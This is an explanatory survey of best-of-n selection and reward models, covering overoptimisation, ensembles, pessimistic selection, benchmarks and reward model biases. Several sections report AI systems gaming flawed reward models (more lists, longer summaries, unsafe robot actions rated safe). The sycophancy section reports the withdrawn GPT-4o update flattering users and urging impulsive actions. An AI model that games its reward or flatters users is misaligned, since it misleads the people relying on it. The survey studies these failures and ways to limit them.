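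With a fixed n, the scores levelled off, sooner for smaller n. The repeated version kept improving, and at a given KL divergence its responses ranked about as high as those from the fixed-n runs. On 7-billion-parameter Gemma models, J-BOND also scored higher at a given divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method at four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 models. But the divergence kept growing throughout the run, so developers still have to decide when to stop before overoptimisation sets in.

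### How close the trained models came

Gui and colleagues use the best and worst of n responses. They calculated how much exact best-of-n changes the log-probability of the best response relative to the worst, compared with the reference model. On average, the change is

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

The target is 1 for n = 2 and about 18.2 for n = 8. Their method, BoNBoN, penalises the squared difference between the policy's change and this target. This penalty alone would allow both responses to become less probable, as can happen with DPO, and in practice it favoured very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary training loss on the best response. Meta made a similar change to DPO for Llama 3, adding a loss on the preferred response with a weight of 0.2.

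In a test on dialogues with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, BoNBoN at n = 8 beat the reference model about 85% of the time. Exact best-of-8 wins 88.9% of the time at a KL divergence of 1.20 nats, so the trained model did about as well as picking the best of five or six responses, while generating only one. Versions of DPO and IPO with similar win rates nearly doubled the average response length, which the estimated KL divergence did not capture well. BoNBoN changed the length much less. The same reward model ranked the training responses and judged the results, so the experiment measures how well BoNBoN imitates best-of-n and gives little evidence about true quality.

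Amini and colleagues got less favourable results for BoNBoN. They trained GPT-2 models to write positive film reviews and looked for the runs that no other trained model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Their own method produced 50% of these runs, DPO 42%, and PPO and BoNBoN 4% each. When they used average score instead of win rate, their method produced 50%, DPO 10%, PPO 33% and BoNBoN 7%. Real best-of-n still did better than all four methods.

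On Reddit summaries, they set n to 100, for which exact selection has a divergence of about 3.6 nats. They scored the results with a larger reward model that was not used in training. Real best-of-100 had the highest average score and win rate at every temperature, and their method came closest to it. Their method clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and was similar to it at higher ones. For one post, at a temperature of 0.5, the reference model's summary scored 3.1, PPO's 4.6, their method's 6.8 and best-of-100's 9.2. They ran PPO at only one penalty strength in this test, so better settings might have narrowed its gap.

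These 2024 experiments show that training can recover much of the gain from selection, but they do not establish which method does so best. The Gui and Amini teams each found their own method closest to best-of-n, and the Sessa team did not compare its method with either of theirs. All three teams evaluated their methods mainly with reward models.

### Training a model for later selection

If a service will use best-of-n, the model that performs best with one response per prompt may not perform best when the response is selected from several. Lambert notes that the more expensive "Pro" versions of chat models often use techniques like best-of-n.

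Suppose one method solves 60% of a set of problems and another solves the remaining 40%. A model that always uses the first method is right 60% of the time, however many responses it writes. A model that picks a method at random for each response is right only 50% of the time with one response. But with four responses and a perfect verifier, it succeeds 94% of the time, because it fails only if all four use the wrong method.

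The benefit of training also shifts towards harder queries. If a model answers a query correctly with probability p, at least one of n draws is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At n = 16, raising p from 5% to 6% increases this probability from 56% to 63%. Raising p from 50% to 51% has almost no effect, because the probability is already above 99.99%. For a single draw, both improvements add one percentage point.

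Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained models directly for their performance after selection. Choosing the highest-scoring response provides no gradient for training to follow, so they developed versions of imitation learning and reinforcement learning that work around this. Their models learned to mix the responses most likely to be best with more varied ones that might suit a particular query better, and best-of-n performance improved. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a related method by Balashankar and colleagues, which adjusts the reward during training to account for the later selection.

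The gain depends on the selector picking the better response. If the reward model is faulty, more varied responses also include more high-scoring mistakes that can be selected.

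## Limiting the harm from wrong scores (from 2023)

Developers who cannot correct a reward model's mistakes can still limit how much those mistakes affect the responses. They can combine several reward models, so that a mistake by one counts for less. They can also select less strictly, or measure in advance how many responses they can safely sample.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, whose scores a program combines into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

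- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean

With the mean, one model that greatly overrates a response can still give it the highest combined score. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. The variance penalty lowers the combined score of responses on which the models disagree, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

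The three rules can each choose a different answer. Suppose three reward models score the Titanic answers as follows, and λ is 0.5.

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, vague | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| B, correct | 2, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C, confident but wrong | 4, 3, −1 | 2.00 | −1 | −0.33 |

The mean selects the wrong answer, C, because two models give it very high scores. The minimum selects the vague answer, A, which no model gives a low score. The variance penalty selects the correct answer only when λ is between 0.25 and about 0.91. A smaller λ selects C, and a larger one selects A.

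The minimum and the variance also need the models' scores to share a zero point, which comparisons do not provide. If the third model added 5 to its score for every answer to this query, C would have the scores 4, 3 and 4, and the minimum would select it, while the mean would rank the answers as before. To address this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) added the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison to the training loss, with a small weight. This penalty pulls every model's scores towards the same zero.

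### What ensembles remove and what they leave

Coste and colleagues used the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models, all starting from the same language model and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the data.

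In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 draws, the gold score did not fall when responses were ranked by the ensemble's minimum score or by its mean score with a variance penalty. It fell with the mean alone when some labels were wrong. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than a single model's when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy (the abstract gives 70%). Four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little.

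Under PPO, which can move a policy much further, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a KL penalty twenty times as strong, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each version. At each size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when two reward models built on different versions of T5 scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the highest score to different summaries more than half the time.

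Ensembles whose members came from different versions worked best. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the starting model 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble built on a single version won 87.3% of the time and a single reward model 85.3%.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every member of the ensemble shared, because the ensemble then made the same errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the training data to roughly 50%. Models trained to improve summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors.

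The two studies agree if a reward model's error has one part that all members share and another part of its own. Let V_s be the variance of the shared part and V_o the variance of each member's own part. If the members' own errors are independent, the error of the mean of k members has variance

V_s + V_o / k

If V_s and V_o both equal 1, going from one model to five lowers the total from 2 to 1.2, and adding more models never brings it below 1. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance cannot help with the shared part either, because both respond only to differences between the models.

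The experiments of Coste and colleagues were less likely to reveal shared errors. Their gold reward model both labelled the training data and measured the results, so if it scored lists too highly, the excess would have counted as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues started from human comparisons and inspected the responses. They also found more overoptimisation when they evaluated responses with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, than with a reward model that was.

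### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models takes five training runs and five scoring passes per response. Members that are pretrained separately are the most useful, but they take far more compute because each one needs its own language model trained from scratch.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that uses less compute by putting three heads on one shared network. In a PPO test with models of 1.3 billion parameters, it reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models. It needed one pass through the training data, compared with three for each separate model. Averaging several linear heads is equivalent to using a single linear head, so any protection has to come from taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement. The heads also depend on the same vectors, which makes shared errors more likely. *UMM-RM*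 (2025) cites a comparison in which separate heads protected less well against overoptimisation than ensemble members that each had their own small set of extra weights, a technique called LoRA.

Weight averaging combines several reward models into one, so scoring takes a single pass and needs no extra heads. The developer trains the models from the same starting network, then averages each weight across them. If the models differ only in their heads, the combined model's score is exactly the mean of their scores. If deeper layers also differ, the score is no longer the exact mean and may not be close to it. According to *UMM-RM*, averaging models trained under different conditions makes scores more reliable on text unlike the training data.

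Averaging the weights of several reward models leaves a single model, which no longer shows where the original models disagreed. The models must also start from the same pretrained network, because the weights of separately pretrained networks do not correspond to one another. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Ramé and colleagues (2024) averaged only models with the same pretraining. This leaves out differences in pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues.

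### Choosing less strictly

Soft best-of-n draws n responses as usual but then picks one of them at random, with higher scores more likely to win. The response with score rᵢ has the probability

e^(rᵢ/T) / (e^(r₁/T) + … + e^(rₙ/T))

The constant T is a temperature. As T approaches 0, the chance of choosing the highest-scoring response approaches 1, which gives ordinary best-of-n. As T grows, each response's chance approaches 1/n, and choosing at random among n draws is equivalent to drawing once.

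Suppose four draws for the Titanic query give A, A, B and C, with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2. At T = 0.25, the program returns the wrong answer C 98% of the time. At T = 1, it returns C 61% of the time and the correct answer B 22% of the time. At T = 4, it returns C 33% of the time and B 26%. Unlike in ordinary best-of-n, the result depends on the size of the gaps between the scores, so a temperature that suits one reward model may be far too high or low for another.

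If T stays fixed while the number of draws grows, the probabilities approach those of the best policy under a KL penalty with β = T, so selection does not always return the highest-scoring response. In the Titanic example at T = 1, average true quality settles at 0.06 instead of falling to −0.5.

A single ordinary draw has an average quality of 0.22. With very many draws, soft selection at its best temperature, about 8, raises this only to 0.224, while best-of-2 reaches 0.27. Soft selection takes no more computation than best-of-n, but it gives up some of the benefit wherever the reward model is right.

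The developer then has to choose T or n. According to Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) in *Whether or Where?*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) developed a tuning method called HedgeTune while studying cases where true quality rises to a single peak and then falls as selection gets stronger. Because there is only one peak, the developer can strengthen selection until true quality stops rising. To do this, the developer has to measure true quality for some responses, because the scores alone don't provide it.

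### Coverage and the risk of more draws

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true quality a selection method can guarantee when the reward model is faulty. For each query, they measure the reward model's error, ε, as the root mean square of score minus true quality over the reference model's responses. The comparison is with some better policy π*, such as one that always gives a correct answer. The coverage of a policy π is

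C(π) = the average over y from π of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

A policy that always gives the correct Titanic answer has a coverage of 1/0.3 = 3.3. If the reference model produced that answer only once in a million draws, the figure would be a million. The coverage condition is that C(π*) is not too large, meaning that the reference model already produces good responses reasonably often. (A lower number therefore means better coverage.)

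Coverage also limits how much error a policy encounters. The average size of the error over π's responses equals its average over the reference model's responses, with each one weighted by π/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the average squared weight, and that average is C(π). So

average error under π ≤ ε × √C(π)

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as probable as it is in a single draw, so its coverage is at most n. The limit on its average error is therefore ε√n, which grows with each additional draw.

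The rise can actually occur. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one bad response, which it overrates by 1 point, enough to rank it first. If the reference model produces that response once in a thousand draws, ε² is only 0.001, and a test on ordinary responses would rarely find the error. But best-of-n with 1,000 draws returns the bad response 63% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of π*. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

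C(π*)/n + ε√n

The first term falls with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*. The second term is the error from the previous step. The two balance when n is about (C(π*)/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall is then about (C(π*) × ε²)^(1/3). They also construct cases in which quality falls as n grows, and cases in which no choice of n brings the shortfall below about ε^(2/3). These are worst cases, so a particular reward model may do much better.

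### A pessimistic rule

No selection method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ × ε√C(π*) once that coverage is 16 or more. Huang and colleagues come within a constant factor of this limit with a method they call InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy that maximises

average score − (β/2) × (C(π) − 1)

The penalty resembles the KL penalty but uses coverage, the quantity that limits the error. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by

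max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, while under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

For the Titanic query with β = 2, λ is −1.4. The multipliers are 0.7 for A, 1.2 for B, 1.7 for C and 0.2 for D, which gives probabilities of 28%, 36%, 34% and 2%. Average true quality is 0.25, above the 0.22 of a single draw and slightly below the 0.27 of best-of-2. It stays at 0.25 no matter how many responses the program draws. With β = 1, the average would be 0.21, lower than for a single draw, so a poor choice of β can still do harm.

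The guarantee follows from three comparisons. Write C for the coverage of the new policy and C* for that of π*.

1. The average score of π* is at most ε√C* below its true quality.
2. The new policy has the highest penalised score, so its average score is at most (β/2)(C* − C) below that of π*.
3. The true quality of the new policy is at most ε√C below its average score.

Adding these up limits the shortfall to ε√C* + (β/2)(C* − C) + ε√C. The two terms that contain C, ε√C − βC/2, can never exceed ε²/(2β), so the penalty cancels the extra error however far the policy moves. That leaves

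shortfall ≤ ε√C* + βC*/2 + ε²/(2β)

With β = ε/√C*, the limit on the right-hand side is 2ε√C*. Halving the reward model's error halves this limit but lowers the best limit for best-of-n by only 37%.

In practice, a program estimates λ from n draws. It then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier and returns the first one it accepts. For scores between 0 and 1, this takes on the order of 1/β draws, because the multipliers cannot get much larger than 1/β. Imitating the KL-penalised policy in the same way can take on the order of e^(1/β) draws. For β = 0.05, 1/β is 20 and e^(1/β) is about 485 million.

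For any fixed β, the limit holds up to constants for every sufficiently large n. Quality may still decline with more draws if it starts above the guaranteed level, but the guaranteed level does not drop. The method needs somewhat more draws than a well-tuned best-of-n, and the best β depends on ε and C*, which the developer does not know.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and science questions with small, now outdated models. In one set of tests, Phi-3-Mini generated the responses and best-of-n used 8,192 draws. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with ordinary draws, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across all the tests were not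 statistically significant.

The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers chose the best β for it but not the best n for best-of-n. They suspect the advantage was small because each answer was either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal in that case.

### Measuring quality among the highest scores

Gui and colleagues try to predict from labelled examples whether a larger n will do harm. Let u again be the share of the reference model's responses with a lower score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. The average true quality of best-of-n is then

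V(n) = the integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹

At n = 64, nearly half the weight is on the top 1% of responses (u > 0.99). An accuracy test that averages over all pairs of responses gives these very little weight.

They prove that V(n) cannot change direction more often than Q(u) does. If quality always rises with rank, more draws never lower V(n). If quality rises and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first n where another draw does not raise V(n).

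How large n must be before a fault matters depends on where the fault is. If Q is wrong only in the top share δ of responses, the fault can change V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true quality. For a fault in the top 0.1%, this limit is about 1% of the range at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000. A test with 32 responses per query therefore cannot show that drawing 1,000 is safe.

Random errors that do not depend on true quality can at worst reduce best-of-n to the quality of a single draw. Gui and colleagues show that quality can fall below that if bad responses have more variable scores than good ones. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 2 is then twice as likely to be right as wrong, but one that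 scores 6 is about 1,500 times as likely to be wrong as right.

The proposed statistic, the tail excess, is the average true quality of the top-scoring responses minus the average for all responses. In the Titanic example, the top 20% consists entirely of C, so the tail excess is −0.5 − 0.22 = −0.72. A negative value is a warning to limit n. The tail excess depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it, but the developer has to know the true quality of every response in the sample.

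Gui and colleagues tested this on public data with 32 responses per query, where an automatic check had marked each response right or wrong. They paired each of 13 reward models with each of five tasks, which gave 65 cases. In each case, they used half the queries to compute the tail excess for the top four responses and choose a limit on n, then tested the limit on the other half. They also swapped the halves, for a total of 130 tests.

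The tail excess was negative in six cases, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy from the second draw on, by up to 17 points at n = 32. One of these was Nemotron-340B, so the decline also occurred with a large reward model. The tail excess was never negative on the other tasks, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions.

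A limit on n clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests. In 98.3% of the possible pairs of one of these nine tests and one of the others, the tail excess was lower in the test where the limit helped. Ordinary ranking accuracy separated the two groups almost as well, at 97.2%, and the difference between the two measures could be chance. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, did worse than guessing.

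In the six cases with a negative tail excess, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average compared with best-of-32. A rank-based form of soft best-of-n gained the same amount, but the tail excess has the advantage of also indicating which n is at risk. It requires labels for dozens of responses to each query, which are easy to get when a program can run the code but hard to get for essays or advice.

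In a second experiment, changing only the reward model's input produced a failure. With 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy showed no clear decline when the Tulu-3 reward model received the problem and the answer together. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. But when the researchers masked the problem and kept the usual chat template, there was no clear decline, so the changed template may have caused much of the failure.

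### A test with simulated robots

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, tested soft selection with a checker whose errors they controlled. A model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements generated up to 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and a program scored the predictions for safety and progress on the task. The researchers made the predictions wrong by adding random errors of about 10 centimetres to objects' positions or by making the simulator's arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The robot was also simulated, but with correct physics.

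Across 60 task cases, the robot finished the task safely 43.8% of the time with one proposal. With 75 proposals, the rate averaged 47.0% with the faulty checkers and reached 49.8% with a checker that had correct physics. Some tasks went much worse with more proposals. When the positions contained random errors, the robot completed a task that involved handing over a soda 50% of the time with 5 proposals but only 10% with 75, though each figure comes from only ten attempts.

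Soft selection among the 75 proposals gave modest gains over picking the highest score:

| Error in the checker | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Random errors in positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the table shows the best of four temperatures, which overstates the method's performance. The best temperature ranged from one sixteenth to one half of the typical spread in scores across the three kinds of error. Two of the results are above the 49.8% for the checker with correct physics. Chance may explain part of this, but that checker was also imperfect because it looked only five control steps ahead.

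Khattar and colleagues also refitted the relative weights of safety and progress, using the correct simulator as the measure of true quality. In one group of tasks, this raised safe completion with 75 proposals from 70% to 86%. But across all the cases they had kept out of the fitting, the new weights changed results little when the arm responded too strongly and made them worse when it responded too weakly.

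A stricter safety rule did not solve the problem. The researchers took saved proposals from the runs with position errors and applied a rule that accepts only actions the checker predicts are safe. The rule led to an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 proposals and in 161 decisions with 75. The checker had predicted that all of these actions were safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have removed them.

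## What reward models get wrong and how they are tested (from 2020)

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models by asking people to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then checking which version scored higher. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people chose it (84.1%). When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

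### Length

The reward model did worse on improvements that made a summary shorter. People chose the improved version 76.4% of the time in these cases, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. That gap of 13.8 percentage points compares with 1.3 across all edits. People also chose the improved version less often when it was shorter, so part of the bias toward longer summaries may have come from the human judges.

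Longer answers are not reliably better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a baseline that judges responses by length alone. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, it picked the right one 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On programming problems it was right only 31% of the time.

To separate length from quality, a developer can give length its own term in the Bradley–Terry model:

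P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( q₁ − q₂ + γ × (L₁ − L₂) )

Here q is the score without the effect of length, L is the length in hundreds of tokens, and γ is a number fitted to the comparisons at the same time as the scores. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an answer wins 69% of the time against one that is 100 tokens shorter. The total gap between them is 0.8, and length accounts for 0.5 of it. The remaining 0.3 is the difference in q, which predicts that the longer answer would win 57% of the time if the two were equally long.

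A developer can train a reward model with this extra term and leave it out when scoring. This overcorrects if longer answers win because they contain more useful information, since γ then captures some of the real difference in quality.

### Agreement with the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the query reveals it. Other work uses the word more broadly, for flattery and excessive validation.

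Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose a user asks whether the Titanic sank in 1913, and the reference model wrongly agrees 30% of the time. If judges choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, that answer scores 0.5 higher. Under the formula for the best policy, the trained model agrees 41% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. If the answers differ in no other way, best-of-16 returns an agreeing answer 99.7% of the time.

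Real responses differ in many ways at once, so the outcome is harder to predict. Sharma and colleagues studied five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found evidence that people are more likely to prefer a response if it is sycophantic, other things being equal. They then measured three kinds of sycophancy while optimising responses against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2:

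- feedback sycophancy, which is praising a text more when the user says they like it
- answer sycophancy, which is changing a factual answer to suit the user's stated belief
- mimicry sycophancy, which is repeating a mistake the user has made

Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-n selection reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy in the model they sampled from. With the same reward model, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that the details of the optimisation matter and left the cause to future work. Part of the explanation may be that training can move a policy much further than selection can.

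Anthropic had trained that reward model on a mixture of human and AI judgments, so its sycophancy may not have come only from people's preference for agreement. Sycophancy may also depend on a language model's size. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. The same overview describes two newer tests of finished language models. SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model gives up its position when a user keeps pressing, and ELEPHANT measures how much a model validates the way users want to see themselves.

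### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

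In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In the later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

Changing the weights of two reward signals can make a flattering reply outscore a frank one, even if the signals themselves stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, a frank reply gets 1 from the primary signal and 0 from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.4 and 1. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the frank reply wins by 0.80 to 0.52. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.50.

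OpenAI said the thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who gives a thumbs-up may have been flattered by the reply, and usually doesn't yet know whether its advice was good. OpenAI reached its diagnosis within a week of the withdrawal and published no experiment to support it, so it is uncertain how much of the change the new signal caused.

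### Formatting and familiar text

Formatting can distort scores, as length can. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant that came to format about half of its answers as lists. A direct test is to score the same content as a paragraph and as a list. If only the content counted, the two scores would be equal. The formula for length also works here, with the number of list items or headings in place of L.

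Reward models also tend to favour text from the language model they were built on. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected eight language models' responses to 977 queries and scored them with many reward models. They converted the scores to ranks for each query because scores from different reward models are not comparable. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked responses from their own family higher than the other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by training data.

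Some researchers have recently tried to make reward models less dependent on such features during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model based on non-negative factors, and the researchers used GPT-5 to analyse what the factors represent. In one test, they trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 queries. Of the three methods tested, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its selections the highest scores, but a separate gold reward model gave those selections the lowest. The gold scores were highest when the researchers combined the Bradley–Terry loss with their method. This test would not detect a bias that the gold reward model shares with the others.

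### Accuracy on pairs

Tests of individual features find only the mistakes that someone thought to look for. Benchmarks test more broadly by measuring how often a reward model ranks responses correctly. In the simplest format, each item has a query, a better response and a worse one. For the Titanic query, the better response might be the short correct answer and the worse one the confident answer with the wrong year. The reward model from the first section scores them 1 and 2, so it fails this item. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so it would also fail with scores of 1 and 1.01. Accuracy is the share of items in which the better response scores higher, and guessing gives 50%.

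RewardBench, which Lambert and other researchers released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 items on ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some items pair a correct program with a faulty one, or a justified refusal with a harmful answer. According to Frick and colleagues, its creators checked the labels by hand but said more research was needed on how the results relate to training.

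Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from two kinds of data. The first is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models without knowing which models wrote them. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover more than 121 languages. The second is 2,555 questions whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each from the same model. The mistakes in these responses are ones the model made naturally, which may be harder to spot than mistakes planted on purpose.

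In 2024 tests, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of human votes and picked the correct answer in 69% of the pairs of responses whose correctness could be checked. The researchers also tested best-of-n selection with n from 1 to 32. With many of the reward models, accuracy on programming problems rose and then fell as n increased.

### Accuracy on longer lists

Best-of-n requires a reward model to find the best response among several. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore added items with one winning response and at least two losing ones. A reward model passes an item only if it scores the winner above every loser. If it ranks each pair correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes 64% of items with two losers and 51% of those with three.

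*RMB* covers 37 situations in which people want help and 12 in which a response could do harm. GPT-4 supplied the quality labels, which agreed with human judges on 75.4% of sampled pairs for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. GPT-4o scored highest overall, averaging 73.8% over pairs and lists. It ranked 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but passed only 63.9% of the lists. Starling-RM-34B was the best of the reward models that output a number, at 71.2%.

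Few reward models did well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings for the top ten models. A developer who picks the model ranked first on one goal may therefore get one that is mediocre on the other.

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 queries, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the queries come from previously unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

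The queries fall into six groups. One group gives precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks whether the response complies. For factual questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the answers independently, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Natural factual errors were harder for reward models to detect than errors that a language model had been told to make.

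Another group contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose "red" scores 3, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 1. Both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, and the gap between "green" and "brown" (1.5) is larger than the gap between "red" and "green" (0.5). If "red" scored 5, the order would be the same, but the gap between the correct answers would be 2.5. The reward model would then lose points, because training on its scores would push the policy towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

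The highest score in the *RewardBench 2* results is 84.1, from one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models by Liu and colleagues.

| Group of queries | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | Claude Opus 4 as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
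| Several good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

These results date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced both general-purpose judges in the table. Precise instructions were the hardest group for all three models, even though a short program can check perfectly whether a response follows them.

New benchmarks in 2026 focus on narrower uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users, and *PRMB* (2026) covers long counselling conversations. *PRMB* evaluates the responses selected by best-of-16 with BERTScore, which compares a response with a reference text. *PRMB* acknowledges that BERTScore does not fully capture whether a reply is appropriate as therapy.

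### Does accuracy predict usefulness?

A benchmark saves work only if reward models that score well on it also lead to better responses. Researchers test this by using many reward models for selection or training and comparing the results with the benchmark scores. *R-Align* (2026) did this for reward models that write out an assessment, and compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that also takes the reasoning into account.

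| Study | How the researchers used the reward models | Correlation between benchmark and result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | best-of-5 | positive for *RMB*, usually higher for lists than for pairs; poor for RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | best-of-16 | 0.87 for *RewardBench 2* |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 0.77 for PPE; negative for RewardBench |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | best-of-n | 0.26 |
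| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 0.37 |
| *R-Align* | reinforcement learning | 0.37 for accuracy; 0.95 for the stricter score |

The evidence is strongest for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on questions in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, using responses from a fairly weak 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. Stronger models answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reward model mattered less, so the correlation of 0.87 may not hold for them. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of subtle errors and style, also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger gains from best-of-n in programming and mathematics.

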